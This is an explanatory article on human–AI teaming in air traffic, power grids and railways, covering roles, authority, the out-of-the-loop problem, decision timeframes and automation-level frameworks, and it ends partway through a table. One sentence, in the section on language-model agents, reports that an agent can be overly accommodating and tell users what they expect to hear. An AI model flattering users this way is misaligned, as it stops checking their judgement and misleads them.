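# Human–AI Teaming: Roles, Collaboration Styles and Decision Timeframes

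## What a human–AI team is

A human–AI team is a group of at least one person and at least one AI system that have distinct roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Air traffic controllers, grid dispatchers, railway staff, military commanders and software developers increasingly share decisions with such systems. The *operator* is the person responsible for the outcome of the work. How much of a decision the operator should keep depends heavily on the time available. An operator may have a minute to respond to two aircraft on converging tracks, but months to plan next winter's maintenance.

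Air traffic controllers give aircraft mandatory instructions, called clearances, that keep them apart and on efficient routes. They already use many kinds of support systems, as *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes, but few of these make decisions. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre tested one that does in a simulator study, *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (2024). Six working controllers each spent 90 minutes managing high-altitude traffic over the Netherlands and part of Germany, with 15 to 30 flights in the airspace at any time. They shared the airspace with the system, which the study called an "automated colleague". As each flight arrived, controllers either took it themselves or delegated it to the system, and they could take a delegated flight back whenever they wanted.

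The automation followed simple rules so that controllers could predict what it would do. It kept its own flights apart by changing their altitude and never turned them. Controllers had to resolve any conflict between its flights and theirs, because it had no information about their plans. The automation handled 77% of the traffic, measured by flight time, but the controllers issued 51% of all clearances. They kept taking flights back, often for less than a minute, to give shortcuts that the automation could not. Their workload ratings were not clearly related to the share of flights they had delegated. A test with six people in light traffic is too small to judge the idea, but the repeated handovers show that the work was far from cleanly divided.

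Researchers who study human teams usually define a team as two or more members with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which a US expert committee wrote with military operations in mind, keeps those three conditions but does not require every member to be human. A soldier's map or helmet improves the soldier's performance but is not a team member, because it has no interdependent role. Several people who each report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either.

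Thomas O'Neill, a psychologist at the University of Calgary, and colleagues used a narrower definition when they reviewed 76 empirical studies of "human–autonomy teams", a common name for human–AI teams. O'Neill explains in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* that the software had to have some agency and a distinct role, and the people involved had to recognise it as a team member. The last condition is hard to apply because, as O'Neill concedes, the studies did not always establish how participants saw the software. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a 2023 review, is stricter still and reserves "teaming" for maximally interdependent collaboration that also includes social bonding.

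The automated colleague barely meets the National Academies' definition. It shared the controller's goal of safe separation and was responsible for its own flights. The two were interdependent because their flights came into conflict, but only one adjusted to the other. The automated colleague would not meet any definition that includes bonding. The National Academies' looser definition is more useful for dividing up work because a designer can check it against the task without first asking how operators feel about the software.

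### Role, collaboration style and authority

Discussions of who is "in control" tend to run three separate matters together. The table pulls them apart, using the simulator.

| Term | Meaning | In the simulator | A change to this alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | What the operator or the AI is responsible for in a decision: noticing, analysing, proposing, deciding, acting, approving or monitoring | The automation detects conflicts among its own flights, picks a solution and issues the clearance | The automation also transfers its flights to the next sector, which the controllers did by hand |
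| Collaboration style | How the AI carries out its role | It displays each clearance it has issued and nothing about its intentions | It adds a short reason to each clearance |
| Authority | The right to make a decision final, or to stop or reverse it | Its clearances take effect at once, and the controller can take back any flight | Its clearances wait for the controller's approval |

*Teammates Instead of Tools* reports a target-identification experiment that varied software agents' authority to make a decision final while keeping their job the same. Each participant oversaw four agents that searched for objects and marked them as friendly, neutral or enemy. In the "consent" condition, a mark counted only once the participant approved it. In the "veto" condition, a mark stood unless the participant changed it.

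Human crews also separate role from authority. One person flies the aircraft and another navigates, but those roles don't determine who commands. The National Academies treat who controls a group as a separate question from whether the group is a team, so counting an AI as a teammate does not imply that people lose control. *Human Machine Performance Envelope. Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant evaluation* (Bonelli, 2026) lists three ways to divide roles between people and AI in air traffic control: by task, by flight, or by mental function, such as analysing information in a busy sector.

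In practice almost everyone leaves overall authority with a person. The six Maastricht controllers held strongly that a human should ultimately be in charge. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, give the main reason: an AI cannot bear full responsibility for a decision, so someone else must. But a right to overrule the AI is worth little to an operator who cannot use it. A NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies report, named five things an operator needs for meaningful control:

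- freedom to choose
- the ability to change what the system does
- enough time to engage with it and change its behaviour
- sufficient understanding of the situation
- the ability to predict the system and the effects of its environment

Time and understanding are the two that automation most easily takes away.

### In, on and out of the loop

An operator is *in the loop* when an action waits for the operator's decision. For example, the assistant proposes a descent, but the controller must send it. An operator is *on the loop* when the AI acts by itself while the operator watches and can override it, as with the delegated flights in the simulator. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, a plan for European air traffic management, includes both arrangements. In one, automation does the supporting calculations and the human makes the final decision. In the other, the controller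 picks which aircraft the automation guides and overrides it when needed. People are *out of the loop* when they have no part in the decision, as when a spacecraft detects a fault and switches itself into safe mode.

An operator who is officially on the loop can in practice be out of it. The concept of *situation awareness* helps explain how. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. For example, an air traffic controller sees two aircraft at the same altitude, understands that their tracks converge, and foresees that they will soon pass less than five nautical miles apart.

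Monitoring gradually reduces this awareness. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming*, describe the resulting *out-of-the-loop problem* as two successive delays. People who have only been watching an automated system are slow to detect that they must step in, and then need more time to work out the system's state. For example, a controller who has watched the automation run a quiet sector for an hour and must suddenly separate two flights first has to reconstruct which clearances the automation gave those flights. Lack of practice makes the problem worse. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* cites controllers who reported that their skills had eroded during the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was little traffic.

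The Delft and Maastricht researchers blame much of this on the usual way of automating, in which the computer takes over one step after another until the person only checks its output. Checking can take as much effort as doing the work, since a controller may have to repeat the analysis to know whether a proposed solution is safe. Their remedy was to assign whole flights to either the controller or the computer, so that the controller kept practising every part of the job. The trial only partly supports this remedy, which cannot keep controllers engaged if they are free to delegate every flight. One controller let the automation run nearly the whole airspace for about an hour, then began redirecting flights by hand to "test" it, which the researchers took as a possible sign of boredom.

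*Appropriate reliance* means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, an air traffic controller should send a descent instruction suggested by the AI if it keeps two aircraft apart, and reject it if it would bring them together. People can rely on the AI too much or too little. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues distinguish complacency, which is checking the system too seldom, from automation bias, which is accepting a suggestion instead of examining the information oneself. Too little trust creates extra work, because the operator does the original task and also checks the AI.

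Trust and reliance can differ widely, as the simulator trial shows. After ten minutes of training, the six controllers reported very low trust in the automated colleague, but they then gave it more than three quarters of the flight time. The researchers did not score whether each decision to delegate was good, so the figure is evidence of heavy reliance but not of whether that reliance was appropriate. The result is a reason to be careful with trust questionnaires, which cannot replace a record of what operators accept and reject.

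### From lists of abilities to language-model agents

The study of dividing work between people and machines also began in air traffic control. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that listed people as better at improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at speed and routine repetition. Designers could then give each task to whichever was better at it. The National Academies accept complementary strengths as a starting point but find such lists insufficient, because they leave out how the tasks depend on one another. In the Maastricht trial, for example, the automation was competent at changing altitudes, but controllers still took flights back because an altitude change was only part of what those flights needed.

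Thomas Sheridan and Gunnar Johannsen gave the standard account of *supervisory control* in 1976. The human sets the system's goals, monitors whether it is working normally, and diagnoses and intervenes when it is not. This arrangement suited power plants and autopilots, but it also created the monitoring job that produces the out-of-the-loop problem.

In 2004 Gary Klein and colleagues argued that automation should be a "team player" and set out ten challenges in making it one. Three of these were making each party predictable to the other, letting the person redirect the machine, and making the machine's status and intentions obvious. This moved attention from which tasks a machine performs to how it behaves alongside someone else. The automated colleague of 2024 met the first two challenges reasonably well but fell short on the third, because it showed its clearances without showing its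 plans.

Lou and colleagues describe agents built on language models as a shift from passive tools to active collaborators that plan several steps ahead, explain themselves, revise their own work and stay in a conversation over a long task. These agents can handle ambiguous requests that older automation could not. Lou and colleagues add that teams need both fixed roles for clarity and fluid roles to adapt when circumstances change. They also point out that an agent can be overly accommodating and tell its users what they expect to hear, a fault that Fitts had no reason to consider. An agent that always agrees with its users is a poor check on their judgement.

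### Tool or teammate?

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems should be called "teammates". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that the word does harm because it overstates what designers can deliver and may leave users misled and disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves human goals and people remain in control. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass had raised similar doubts about robots in 2007. The National Academies set out Shneiderman's argument before answering it.

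The National Academies' committee conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being effective teammates, but it defended the word as a design target. Team members adapt and back each other up in ways that separate individuals do not, and the committee wanted designers to draw on decades of research on how they do this. It added that the need for coordination grows as a technology becomes more capable. Shneiderman had objected that a non-human should not be classed as a teammate, and the committee answered that military units have long worked with birds and mammals. It also rejected the assumption that calling a person and an AI system a team makes them equal in capabilities, responsibilities or authority.

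Shneiderman worries about what users will believe, and a careful definition in a committee report offers little protection against that. Lyons et al. (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, observe that people readily accept an autopilot but feel uncertainty and fear about an autonomous wingman, although safety depends on a sophisticated machine in both cases. Expectations clearly vary with what people take the machine to be. Public officials seem to recognize this. Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*, reports the US transportation secretary's assurance that AI will "assist, not replace" controllers and remain under human oversight.

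The experiments support the committee's view that interdependence matters and Shneiderman's view that performance falls short of the promise. O'Neill reports that interdependence led to positive outcomes across the 76 studies and that training people and software together consistently helped. Mixed teams still tended to perform worse than all-human ones. The National Academies describe an experiment that shows how this can happen, in which a synthetic crew member helped two people fly a drone. It communicated adequately in restricted English but did not anticipate what its crewmates needed to know, so they had to ask, and the crew processed targets more slowly. Over time the humans adopted its habits, and coordination broke down across the whole crew.

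Those studies all predate today's language-model agents, and O'Neill notes that they were laboratory simulations, mostly with student teams and little at stake. More recent work has not removed the difficulty. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 studies from 2015 to 2025 and cites an earlier review that found lower trust, weaker shared understanding and coordination problems in teams that include AI. The 2026 review itself concludes that human–AI teams work best when users can form accurate expectations of the AI and adjust how much they delegate as a task progresses. None of these findings test whether the team metaphor is useful to designers, because a human–AI team can perform worse than an all-human one and still perform better than it would have if its designers had not thought about teamwork.

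People who build these systems for aviation are less enthusiastic about the idea of human–AI teams than the researchers are. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues ran a workshop with 20 practitioners from JARVIS, a European project developing digital assistants for cockpits, control centres and airports. The participants wrote down their concerns in two silent three-minute rounds, then discussed one another's systems in groups for ten minutes. Two human-factors experts sorted the resulting 103 statements into 13 topics. Very few statements concerned how teams work. Design around the human user came up most often, with 15 mentions, followed by trust with 11 and direct information exchange between person and machine with 10.

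Several participants doubted that they were building teammates, and one asked, "Do we want an AI teammate or do we want a smart system?" They described their current products as "a clever tool delivering information" and saw several intermediate steps between that and a teammate. Some wondered whether the European aviation regulator's AI levels, which place "human–AI teaming" between assistance and advanced automation, could capture such differences.

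The session lasted 25 minutes and drew on a single project's management meeting, so it records the participants' concerns rather than surveying the industry. Their doubts are compatible with the committee's position, since the committee was describing a goal and the participants were describing what they had. Their practical questions apply whether or not the arrangement is called a team. They asked how an operator could hand over a task with little effort, whether the AI should offer help when it detects a high workload, and who answers for the outcome if the automation suddenly fails. JARVIS has since tested its air traffic assistant with eight experienced controllers, comparing advice learned from real controllers' decisions with advice drawn from expert judgement. When Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported on the trials, SESAR considered it too early to give results.

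## Sorting decisions by the time they allow

An operator can check an AI's suggestion, or stop an action the AI has announced, only if the decision can wait long enough. Before dividing a decision between the two, a designer therefore needs to know how long it can wait. Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

- *Time available* is the time between the moment a decision can first be recognised and the last moment at which acting still helps.
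- *Planning horizon* is how far ahead the effects considered in the decision lie.
- *Run length* is how long an AI works without human input.

The time available, the planning horizon and the AI's run length can differ greatly within one decision. Suppose a storm brings down a transmission line and pushes its power onto a neighbouring line, which can bear the overload for about ten minutes. The dispatcher has that long to reroute power by opening and closing switches at a substation. The new arrangement may then stay in place for several days until a crew repairs the fallen line, and a nearby town may depend on a single connection during that time. The time available is about ten minutes, and the planning horizon is several days. If an AI works out the switching and then waits for the dispatcher, its run length is a few seconds.

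A coding agent can work for a long time without doing anything urgent. It may write software for eight hours while its user sleeps, and the user can discard the result in the morning.

Confusing these quantities leads to bad designs. Developers who consider only the ten minutes available for switching may build an AI that clears the overload without accounting for how exposed the town will be for the rest of the week. If they consider only the consequences, they may require a review that no dispatcher could finish in ten minutes.

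Designers can also change the time available for a decision, because both its start and its deadline can move. Better forecasts let people recognise sooner that a decision is needed. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, cite a proposed assistant for grid operators that would raise an alarm in advance when it has little confidence in its own actions, so that the operator is not surprised when it fails. The deadline usually comes before the event to be avoided. If two aircraft will come too close in four minutes, and a turn needs ninety seconds to open a safe gap, the controller has two and a half minutes to decide.

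### The phases of real operations

Air traffic, power grids and railways already divide their work by time.

| Domain | Phase | When | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic | Strategic | Years to months before the flight | Plan routes and airspace capacity |
| Air traffic | Pre-tactical | Days to hours before | Match controllers and airspace to the expected traffic |
| Air traffic | Tactical | During the flight | Issue clearances that keep aircraft apart |
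| Power grid | Day-ahead | The day before | Schedule power plants and check for lines that could overload |
| Power grid | Intraday | Hours before | Revise the schedule as forecasts of wind, sun and demand change |
| Power grid | Real time | Minutes or seconds | Reroute power and adjust generation |
| Railway | Timetable | Months before | Assign trains to tracks and times |
| Railway | Rescheduling | Minutes to hours after a disruption | Hold, reroute or cancel trains |

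AI can help busy operators without having to act in seconds if it is used in an earlier phase. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that the main limit on airspace capacity is how much traffic controllers can monitor on the day. Controllers could be given better tools for that day, or planners could use AI up to a week earlier to spread flights and staff more evenly, with ample time to review its recommendations. Planning ahead is easier to supervise, but it depends on forecasts, and any errors in the plan reach the tactical controller, who has the least time to correct them.

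Grid dispatchers have less help with urgent work. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, engineers who face an overloaded line still search for a remedy largely by hand, using forecasts, simulations and experience. This can take up much of the time available. Protective relays already handle events that are too fast for people, disconnecting faulty equipment in a fraction of a second according to settings that engineers chose beforehand.

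The time available for railway rescheduling decisions varies widely. A dispatcher may have two minutes to decide which of two late trains goes first through a junction, but several hours to plan a replacement service around a blocked line. Swiss Federal Railways uses software that monitors traffic in real time and offers routing options. A designer cannot tell from the phase alone whether the dispatcher has time to compare those options.

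### How theories connect cooperation with time

The psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc distinguished three kinds of cooperation, each covering a longer period than the last. *Cooperation in action* concerns the next few moments, as when a controller in the Maastricht trial of the automated colleague moved a flight out of the way of one that the automation was handling. *Cooperation in planning* maintains a common view of goals and intentions over a longer period, and the trial had almost none of it. *Cooperation about the cooperation*, which Hoc called meta-cooperation, develops as partners learn what to expect of each other and settle how they will work. The controllers' brief training left little time for this.

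Erik Hollnagel, who studied how people and machines jointly control a process, objected to models that put control on one level at a time. A driver can hold a lane, overtake and keep an eye on the fuel gauge simultaneously. In 2003 Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, described driving as four control loops that run at once:

- *Tracking* keeps the car at its intended speed and position, with corrections that take less than a second.
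- *Regulating* sets those target speeds and positions, for example during an overtaking manoeuvre, and takes between a second and a minute.
- *Monitoring* follows the car's condition, the traffic and any hazards, for ten minutes or for the whole trip.
- *Targeting* sets the destination and the desired arrival time. It takes a few minutes, mostly before departure.

Targeting takes only a few minutes' thought but governs the entire journey, which again shows that the time a decision takes is a poor guide to how much it affects. The durations also leave a gap between regulating and monitoring, and many control-room decisions fall into it because they take between one and ten minutes.

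Hollnagel and colleagues rated the scope for automation as high in tracking, medium in regulating and low in the other two loops. That ranking reflects the cars of 2003, and navigation software now does much of the route planning. Their account of how disturbances spread is less dated. A new arrival time can lead a driver to overtake more riskily, and a safety system that suddenly brakes can disrupt a manoeuvre the driver has begun. Automating one loop therefore changes the work in the others, even if a person still does that work.

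In 2026, *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, by Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, used the four loops to analyse 22 airline crews in a flight simulator. Twelve crews approached an airport in a Boeing 747. Wind and poor visibility forced them to abandon the landing, the autopilot stopped following the selected heading, and a bird strike disabled one engine and damaged two others. The other ten crews flew an Airbus A330 with an overheating engine. Lightning then made the aircraft's automatic thrust control unreliable while a storm approached the airport they had just left.

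Crews that performed well tended to move often and regularly between the loops, for example from correcting the heading to reconsidering where to land. The researchers' analysis also agreed with ratings by industry experts. These findings support the idea that crews need to keep all the loops in view, but they do not establish that moving between loops causes good performance, because a crew that is coping well has more attention to spare for the wider situation.

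In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (2019), Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues separate three layers by how time-critical they are. In a vehicle, the operational layer is steering and stabilising, the tactical layer is the next manoeuvre, and the strategic layer is the route. They compare this to moving a table, where two people carry it, a third tells them when to turn, and all three may have agreed beforehand where it should go. A fourth, "cooperational" layer spans the other three and consists of communication about how the partners work together, much like Hoc's meta-cooperation.

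People and machines can divide the work differently at each layer. A driver might choose the route alone, take turns with the automation choosing manoeuvres, and steer at the same time as the automation. A single label such as "partly automated" would not show these differences.

The names of the layers can cause confusion when people from different fields work together, because each field defines them differently. "Strategic" refers here to the route of one journey, but in air traffic it refers to plans made months or years ahead. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) uses "strategic autonomy" for a nation's or organisation's freedom to choose its broad security goals, and "tactical autonomy" for units that act independently within a mission. A design document should state durations instead of using these words.

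Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, argued that established models lacked a way to represent events unfolding over time. Their Joint Control Framework treats the abstractness of a decision and its timing as separate matters. It has six levels of abstraction:

1. physical objects
2. the way a plan is carried out in the situation at hand
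3. general plans and procedures
4. priorities and trade-offs
5. overall goals
6. "frames", meaning a person's understanding of what kind of situation this is

Analysts draw the levels as six parallel lines, with time running from left to right. They mark the points on these lines where someone can perceive, decide and act.

One example is a landing clearance in a control-tower simulator. The controller reads an aircraft's position and call sign on the radar, which is the lowest level of information, and recognises that the aircraft is ready to land, which is a judgement at the highest level. The controller then checks the wind, scans the runway and gives the clearance. A designer who assumed that abstract judgements are slow would wrongly classify the first step as slow.

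Lundberg and Johansson add that either the process or the person may set the pace, and that some decision points follow an organisation's calendar. For example, a maintenance plan for next year has to be decided by Thursday if that is when the meeting to settle it takes place.

All four accounts describe cooperation on several levels, with broad goals guiding immediate actions, but they define the levels differently. Flemisch and colleagues define them by urgency, while Hollnagel and colleagues define them by the kind of control and then attach typical durations. Flemisch and colleagues, like Hoc, also include cooperation about the cooperation itself, for which Hollnagel's model has no separate loop.

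Lundberg and Johansson's separation of time from abstraction is the most useful for sorting decisions. Rerouting power after the storm is both urgent and far-reaching, so it doesn't fit naturally into a scheme where urgent decisions are supposed to be narrow. However, the evidence for their framework is limited to worked examples, including the landing clearance and a prototype for managing city drone traffic. These show that analysts can use the notation, but not that it improves designs.

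In 2026 Lundberg, Duchevet and Spyrou combined the six levels with the usual scale from manual to fully automatic work, and used both in online workshops to assess six proposed digital assistants for aviation. Most assistants spanned several steps of the automation scale. An assistant may carry out one decision by itself and only advise on another, so designers should sort individual decisions rather than whole systems.

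### How time pressure changes decisions

People under time pressure rely more on intuition and rules of thumb, attend to the most conspicuous cues and often put speed before accuracy, according to the review in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026). Some psychological models explain this by proposing that people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold for acting, and that a deadline lowers the threshold.

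Stress adds to these effects, and it can begin as soon as someone expects to run short of time. It can impair memory, reduce the number of alternatives a person considers and strengthen commitment to the first choice. Expertise offers some protection, because experienced people often have rules of thumb that work well in uncertain conditions. Thirty seconds may therefore be enough for a veteran dispatcher but far too little for a trainee.

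Groups under time pressure focus on finishing and agreeing, and they examine fewer alternatives. This can work well in routine situations, but in complex ones the group may settle on an answer too early. Teams may report less workload than people working alone because members can share tasks, but a sudden rush can still overload one member. Meanwhile, people's assumptions about what their partners, including any AI, are doing may go out of date.

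Neerincx and colleagues point out that meaningful human control depends on when a decision occurs as well as on having enough time. Time pressure can also lead people to rely on decision support when they should not, an effect researchers have examined in experiments on AI advice.

The review ends with six guidelines for planning the work of people and AI agents:

- Anticipate events, workload and shortages.
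- Let the division of tasks change with urgency and workload.
- Prepare routines in advance.
- Adapt the flow of information and the way tasks are done to the situation.
- Build ways to calibrate trust into the work.
- Monitor performance, collaboration and the condition of team members continuously.

Neerincx and colleagues drew these guidelines from the literature and two expert workshops, one with 21 participants, but did not test whether teams that follow the guidelines perform better.

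Two of the guidelines directly affect decision time. Anticipation gives people more time because they recognise the decision sooner, and prepared routines, including the agreed patterns of action known as plays, reduce the time they need. Trust calibration, however, could make decisions slower. Neerincx and colleagues suggest dialogues in which an agent prompts operators to question automated output, and they expect these to be particularly valuable under time pressure. They also want the dialogues to add little mental effort, but an operator with twenty seconds hardly has time for any dialogue. Such prompts seem better suited to training, debriefing and slower decisions.

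### Sorting the decisions

A designer can sort the work of a control room in six steps:

1. **List the decisions.** "Handle the overload" is too broad, because it includes whether to act, which switches to use and when to restore the normal arrangement.
2. **Record the time available.** Past incidents are a good source. The shortest plausible case matters more than the average, since a design that works on an average day may fail in a storm.
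3. **Record the time a person needs.** Measure this with operators who are busy with other work, because someone waiting for an alarm will respond unusually fast.
4. **Record the cost of delay.** Note how the cost grows as well as how large it is. An overloaded line may cause little harm for nine minutes and a great deal in the tenth.
5. **Record the cost of error.** Count the effects for as long as they last, so that the planning horizon enters the assessment here.
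6. **Record reversibility.** Keep the action separate from its consequences. A dispatcher can close a switch again in minutes but cannot undo the harm from an outage.

The designer should first compare the time available with the time a person needs. If the person needs longer, any arrangement that waits for their decision will fail. If there is time to spare, the two costs and the reversibility indicate how much checking is worthwhile. Formulas can make that comparison precise, but ratings of "low" and "high" are enough for a first sort. The designer chooses the run length last, based on the other entries.

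### A time budget

A time budget breaks down the time a person needs. Suppose an AI announces that it will act in five seconds unless the operator stops it. Those five seconds are the *veto window*, the time an operator has to stop an action that the AI has announced. The following figures are illustrative:

2 s to notice + 5 s to understand + 3 s to choose + 2 s to act = 12 s

When the window to intervene closes, the operator has noticed the announcement and spent three seconds trying to understand it. They would need another seven seconds to stop the action, so they have formal authority over it but no practical way to use it.

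The operator could still press the stop button in four seconds, without understanding the situation or choosing a response. A reflex like this is useful where stopping is always safe, as it may be with a robot arm, but in the grid example it would leave the line overloaded.

Understanding the situation takes the largest share of this time, which is consistent with the out-of-the-loop problem. Flemisch and colleagues report that when drivers take over from automation, regaining situation awareness delays them more than returning their hands and feet to the controls.

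Extending the window to twelve seconds would leave no margin. An operator on the telephone may need more than two seconds to notice an announcement, and handling three simultaneous announcements one after another would take 36 seconds. The AI could announce its intention earlier, or the display could keep the operator informed so that they need less time to understand the situation. If neither is possible, the operator's authority has to come from limits set in advance or the ability to reverse the action afterwards.

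The table below sorts five decisions from the control room of a high-voltage grid, again with illustrative figures. Nobody can take part in the first decision as it happens, so people have to control it beforehand by choosing the relay's settings. The second leaves only four minutes to spare, which a slow explanation or another alarm could use up. The other three leave people enough time to examine alternatives and consult colleagues.

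| Decision | Time available | Time a person needs | Cost of delay | Cost of error | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a short-circuited line | 0.1 seconds | 12 seconds | Very high: damaged equipment and a wider outage | Moderate: a healthy line goes out of service | Easy: reconnect the line within minutes |
| Reroute power around an overloaded line | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | Low at first, then very high when the line fails | High: another line overloads and customers lose power | Mixed: switches reset in minutes, but the harm from an outage remains |
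| Start extra generation for the evening peak | 3 hours | 30 minutes | Rising: slower, cheaper plants cease to be an option | Moderate: wasted fuel or too little reserve | Partial: stopping a plant after it has started is costly |
| Approve tomorrow's shutdown of a line for repairs | 8 hours | 1 hour | Low: a repair crew may lose a day | High: one further fault could cut off supply | Partial: the crew needs hours to return the line to service |
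| Schedule next winter's maintenance | 3 months | 2 weeks | Low until contractors' calendars fill up | High: too many lines out of service during peak demand | Easy until the operator signs contracts, then costly |

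## Choosing who does what

A designer who knows how long a decision can wait still has to choose who notices the problem, who analyses it, who proposes a response, and who decides, acts, approves and monitors. Researchers and regulators have produced many frameworks for dividing these roles. Some measure how much the computer does, while others measure how much authority the operator keeps or what the operator can do. A framework that covers only one of these can miss a serious problem with another.

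### Ten levels and four functions

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Later researchers simplified the wording, and the usual version runs as follows:

1. The operator does everything without the computer's help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
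5. It carries out its suggestion if the operator approves.
6. It gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the operator afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the operator only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the operator.

Different steps on this scale change different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the operator sees. If the operator does nothing, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator finds out afterwards.

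A single number also cannot describe a system that watches everything and decides nothing. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation:

- *Acquiring information* means sensing and recording data, such as the positions of trains.
- *Analysing information* means drawing inferences from the data, such as when two trains will meet.
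- *Selecting a decision* means choosing among alternatives, such as which train goes first.
- *Acting* means carrying out the choice, such as setting the points.

Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to choose a level of automation for each function and consider how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. The designers would then adjust the level for how reliable the automation is and how harmful a bad outcome would be. Noticing, analysing and acting each match one of the four functions, while proposing and deciding both belong to the third. None of the four covers approving or monitoring, so a designer has to add them.

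A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues supports the split. More automation improved performance while it worked but worsened performance when it failed. This decline was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. Drawing on this research, the National Academies similarly advise that AI is least likely to leave people out of the loop when it helps them understand events, and most likely to do so when it completes a whole function. Intermediate levels of automation gave operators better situation awareness than full automation did, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem. This evidence comes from older automation in simulated tasks, but operators can lose track of newer systems in the same way.

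### The European aviation levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) based its own levels on the four functions in a March 2024 concept paper. It added authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other member's approval.

| Level | What the AI does | Operator's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Helps acquire or analyse information | Full | A prediction of an aircraft's climb rate |
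| 1B: assistance | Helps choose a decision | Full | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts automatically, under the operator's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon |
| 2B: collaboration | Takes some decisions and acts on them, under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a single pilot |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a person able to override it when alerted | Limited | Drones whose supervisor can end one flight after an alert |
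| 3B: non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no operator involved | None | |

Levels 2A and 2B differ in authority, but also in whose goal the AI serves and how tasks are divided. In cooperation (2A), the AI helps the operator reach the operator's own goal, and designers fix the division of tasks beforehand. In collaboration (2B), the two share a goal and an understanding of the situation, and they can redivide the work as they go. EASA separates the *allocation scheme*, which is every task the AI may ever receive, from the *allocation pattern*, which is the set of tasks it is doing now. For example, an AI that manages altitude might control only speed during cruise but also flaps and thrust during the climb. The scheme stays fixed at both levels, while the pattern can change in real time only at 2B.

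The automated colleague in the Maastricht trial shows how hard this boundary is to apply. It chose and issued clearances without approval, and flights moved back and forth during the session, which suggests 2B. But 2A also seems to fit, because it had no information about the controllers' plans and could not discuss the division of work. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, so the automated colleague would count as a collaborator even though it could do little of what collaboration is supposed to involve.

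EASA gives each product one permanent level, set by its most advanced capability. This is convenient for certification, since the level determines how much evidence an applicant must supply. But it is too coarse for deciding who does what during a controller's day, because a tool that usually gives advice and occasionally acts by itself has the same level all day.

The levels have changed somewhat since 2024. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the operator may be remote or absent. According to the blog summary *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposal keeps levels 1A to 3B and allows "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring a person would otherwise do. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for AI that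 processes information in the background without interacting with an operator or contributing to a decision.

Binding rules are further off. EASA proposed general standards for assisting and cooperating systems in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet answered the public comments. A planned second proposal would apply those standards to individual areas of aviation.

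### Frameworks built around the operator's part

The AI4REALNET project, which covers power grids, railways and air traffic, uses three broad modes. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe them as follows:

- In *AI-assisted full human control*, the AI gathers and combines information and may suggest good options, but only the operator acts. GridOptions, a planning tool in a grid control room, works this way.
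- In *joint human–AI decision-making*, each can observe, decide and act independently. They need two-way communication so that both know who is doing what, when and how.
- In *full AI-based control*, the AI performs simple, self-contained functions, and the operator combines them to accomplish a task. If something fails, the operator must be able to step in and control the details.

The third mode's name is misleading because a person still directs the work. For example, a rail dispatcher might tell one function to hold a train and another to find a path around a closed section. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that no single division of work suits every setting and that operators should gain experience with a tool in the first mode before anyone tries the others.

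*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It illustrates them with one agent whose model and tools stay the same and who is asked at every level to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| User's role | What happens to the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports | Direct every step |
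| Collaborator | The agent reads the reports while the user analyses the data | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| Consultant | The agent does the research and asks which topics deserve more depth | Comment, pause the work and request changes |
| Approver | The agent asks only for a password it lacks or for agreement to a consequential step | Approve or reject |
| Observer | The agent produces the whole report | Read the activity log and use an emergency stop |

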